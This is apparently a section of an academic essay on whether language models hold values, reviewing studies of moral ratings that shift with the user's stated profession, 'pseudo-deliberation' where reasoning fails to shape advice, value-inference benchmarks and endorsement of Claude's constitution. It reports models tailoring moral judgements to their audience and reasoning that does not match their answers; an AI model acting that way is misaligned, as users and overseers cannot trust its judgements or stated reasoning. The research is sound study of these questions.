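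Deliberation surely explains some of the depth of people's dispositions, but a disposition can also be deep without reasoning. A sister who loves her brother wouldn't abandon him in response to a cleverly worded request, because her love doesn't depend on how the request is phrased. She wouldn't need to think it over. Huckleberry Finn stayed loyal to Jim even though his deliberation went against it. The models Millière describes may therefore lack depth because they care about nothing, as well as because they can't deliberate.

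Millière defines the problem in terms of behaviour to avoid the question of whether models have values. He notes that having moral values might require beliefs, desires, intentions or self-awareness, which present models plausibly lack, but he doesn't claim that models have no values.

Heylighen accepts that models have no values of their own in the way that organisms do, but he thinks human values are implicit in how they select their answers. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly continue with something like "wrong" rather than "a type of motor sport". The people who wrote the texts it learned from held certain values, so the morally acceptable ending is also the probable one. The model selects it without listing the possible endings and rating them morally. Heylighen calls the result "acquired preferences".

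If Heylighen is right, a model can be guided by values without deliberating, just as the consulting view implies a person can. But a model that predicts what people would call wrong may know what they value without valuing it. Heylighen also relies too heavily on the decency of published writing. According to Millière, models that have only learned to predict text are liable to produce hate speech and show no particular tendency to refuse harmful requests. Much of the good behavior that Heylighen attributes to the writers evidently comes from later training.

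In *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026) tested how steady such preferences are when a model answers at once. In each of 12,000 conversations, a simulated user mentioned having one of 20 professions and discussed the work neutrally, without expressing any moral opinion. The user then asked the model to rate immediately, from 0 to 100, how wrong a certain kind of act was.

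The user's profession affected both models' ratings of all ten acts. Between the professions that got the most lenient and the harshest ratings, the average rating of breaking the law differed by 36 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 22 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. For some users, including judges, GPT-4.1 mini rated breaking the law as worse than killing. Gemini rated killing close to 100 for every profession.

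The wrongness of breaking the law in general doesn't depend on who is asking, so these shifts don't look like responses to reasons. High self-monitors also adjust their answers to their audience, but we look at what else they do instead of concluding that they value nothing. The ratings therefore count against treating a model's quick answer as a report of a settled value, and they suggest that some of its preferences, such as the one about killing, are much more settled than others.

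### Advice that departs from stated values

In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) tested whether a model keeps closer to its values when it reasons before answering. They used 4,941 dilemmas on which someone might want advice, and ten broad values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including benevolence, security, achievement and self-direction.

For each dilemma, the model first rated whether advice to the user should encourage each value, discourage it or stay neutral. In a separate task it gave advice directly, and in another it reasoned through four steps before advising. A second model then identified which values the advice encouraged or discouraged. The second model's judgements agreed reasonably well with those of human annotators.

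One of the measures is the average distance between ratings and advice. If $v_k$ is the model's rating of value $k$ and $a_k$ is the position its advice takes, each being 1 (encourage), 0 (neutral) or −1 (discourage), the distance for one dilemma is:

$$D = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{10} |v_k - a_k|$$

Suppose the sister asks whether to take the job in the other city. The model has rated benevolence and self-direction as values to encourage and the other eight as neutral. If its advice encourages benevolence but discourages self-direction, the ratings and the advice differ by two steps on one value, so the distance is 2/20, or 0.1.

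The average distance for GPT-4o was 0.1685 when it advised directly and 0.1785 when it reasoned first. This small difference amounts to one extra step of disagreement in every five dilemmas. An example of one step is staying neutral about a value the model had said it would encourage.

Rakshit and colleagues also scored how closely the ratings agreed with the advice, with 1 being perfect agreement. They compared four models on about 500 of the dilemmas.

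| Model | Advising directly | Reasoning first | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Agreement fell in three of the models and rose in Gemini 3 Flash, and none of these changes is likely due to chance. Rakshit and colleagues call the failure *pseudo-deliberation*, because the reasoning looks principled but doesn't bring the advice into line with the values. They found that values such as power, achievement and stimulation often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its advice.

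That description may be too harsh. The study treats the model's initial ratings as its values and counts every departure from them as a failure. But a person who says that self-direction is worth encouraging may think about the sister's situation and conclude that it matters less there. Their advice would then depart from their rating because they had reasoned well. They would also mention a consideration, decide that something outweighed it, and leave it out of their final advice. The scores can't show whether a model is consulting its values badly or revising them.

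In a further experiment, which counts more strongly against the models, the researchers built a system that looked for mismatches with the ratings and corrected either GPT-4o's reasoning or its final advice. Correcting only the reasoning raised the agreement score from 0.43 to at most 0.44, while rewriting the advice raised it from 0.45 to 0.58. Rewriting advice to fit the ratings naturally improves the score, but correcting the reasoning should have helped too if the advice depended closely on it. On the constitutive view, a model's reasoning is relevant to whether it has values only if that reasoning can change what the model does, and here it seems to have had little effect on the advice.

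These results concern reasoning that the researchers requested in a prompt. Developers now train leading models to reason before answering, and we can't infer from a study of GPT-4o how closely these models' answers follow their reasoning. It may be relevant that Gemini 3 Flash, the newest of the four, was the only one that improved.

### Inferring what a person values

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Deep Value Benchmark* whether models can tell what others value. Borrowing from Frankfurt, they describe deep values as things people want to want, and shallow preferences as things people simply want.

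A patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant that has seen these choices must predict whether she would prefer a specialist who explains things well or a family doctor who doesn't. If it picks the specialist, it has generalised from what she values rather than from the coincidence that her past choices were all family doctors.

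The benchmark uses the same design with choices between AI tools. In the examples, each value always goes with one superficial feature. For instance, a user might always choose a harmless tool that uses formal language over a fair one that uses informal language. The test question swaps the features, so the model has to choose between a harmless but informal tool and a fair but formal one. The researchers used 400 combinations of values, features and settings, and showed the models 5, 20 or 40 earlier choices.

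Across nine models, the prediction followed the deeper value only 30 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and every model scored below chance. Seeing more examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, the rate fell to 25 per cent. Telling them to go by the deeper value raised the rate only to 33 per cent.

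A model that follows the superficial feature isn't necessarily wrong, since the user's earlier choices fit both explanations equally well. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value isn't always reasonable. The 33 per cent score is harder to excuse, because by then the models had been told what the researchers wanted. They did well when someone named the values at stake, so they seem to have trouble recognising a value from a pattern of choices.

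None of this shows whether the models have values themselves, since someone with firm convictions may still be very bad at guessing another person's. But it matters for anyone who would let a model plan for a dementia patient like Martha. A helper meant to serve her values would first have to see that she cares about helping people, and not just about going to a particular clinic on Tuesdays.

### Reasoning over a written policy

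Millière summarises a training method called *deliberative alignment*, which OpenAI introduced in 2024. The company first trains a model on examples in which the reasoning refers to the relevant parts of a written safety policy. It then uses another model, which is given the policy, to evaluate new responses, and uses those evaluations for further training. In early results, OpenAI's o1 blocked more harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones. Millière considers this a promising direction because it aims at deliberation about norms, but he doesn't think it has solved the problem.

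The reasoning in this method is mostly consultation. The model works out what an existing policy, written by the company, implies for a particular request. A civil servant can apply a regulation conscientiously and think it pointless. If she does, we learn from her reasoning what the regulation requires but nothing about what she values. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, point out that having a rule in view isn't the same as being governed by it.

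Some of the model's reasoning also goes beyond consulting a policy. A policy against helping people cause harm doesn't settle whether to give a novelist a realistic account of a burglary. To answer her, the model has to make the policy more definite, as the father did when he settled on being home for dinner, though he started from something that already mattered to him.

### Endorsing a constitution

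*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. Anthropic uses the document in training and thinks it is more likely to "cultivate good values during training" because it explains its reasons at length. The company also hopes that Claude will endorse the values when it reflects on them. Shany observes in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the document relies mostly on broad standards rather than clear-cut rules, which leaves more for the model to work out in each case.

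Anthropic hopes for more than a model that applies a policy correctly, and both sides of the dispute about values could make sense of that hope. A defender of the consulting view would say that if training succeeds, Claude will have the values before it reflects, and reflection will let it recognise them. Korsgaard would say that the values become reasons for Claude only when it endorses acting on them. On the modest constitutive view, which falls between these two, Claude must be able to assess the values but need not have done so.

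Anthropic had four Claude models read the whole of *Claude's Constitution* and answer 25 times each whether they endorsed it, according to a web page of the same name. Claude Mythos Preview began all 25 answers with a yes. Claude Opus 4.6 also endorsed the document consistently, though only after working through some tensions in it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed it in 48 per cent of its answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 16 per cent. In one favourable answer, the model wrote that the values "feel like mine rather than like a costume I'm wearing".

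The endorsement may be circular. If a company trains a model on a document and then asks it to evaluate the document, a favourable answer may show only that the training worked. The training may also have shaped the standards the model uses to evaluate the values. Human upbringing raises the same difficulty. The sister's parents taught her to look after her brother, and they probably also taught her most of what she would appeal to if she asked whether they had been right.

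But the sister also lives by the values she endorses, so we don't rely on her endorsement alone. Hall and colleagues' reversed questionnaires showed that a fluent endorsement is weak evidence of someone's values, even in people. It would help to know whether Claude would endorse a version of the constitution with several values reversed, and whether its conduct in unrelated tasks fits the version it endorses.

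A person who reflects on her values and concludes that one of them is mistaken may behave differently for the rest of her life. A model's weights don't change during a conversation, so if it reaches the same kind of conclusion, the effect will normally end with the conversation unless the model leaves notes for itself or its developers act on what it wrote. Within the conversation, its reasoning can apply values and make them more definite, and might even lead it to adopt a new aim temporarily.

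Lasting changes come from training, and reasoning plays a part there too. If a line of reasoning leads to responses that score well, training makes similar reasoning and responses more likely in future. This depends on the score and not on the quality of the argument, so training can reinforce a bad argument if the response scores well. The father also came to value the dinners through repetition, but his feelings about them helped. We have no good evidence that anything in a model's training plays the part his feelings did.
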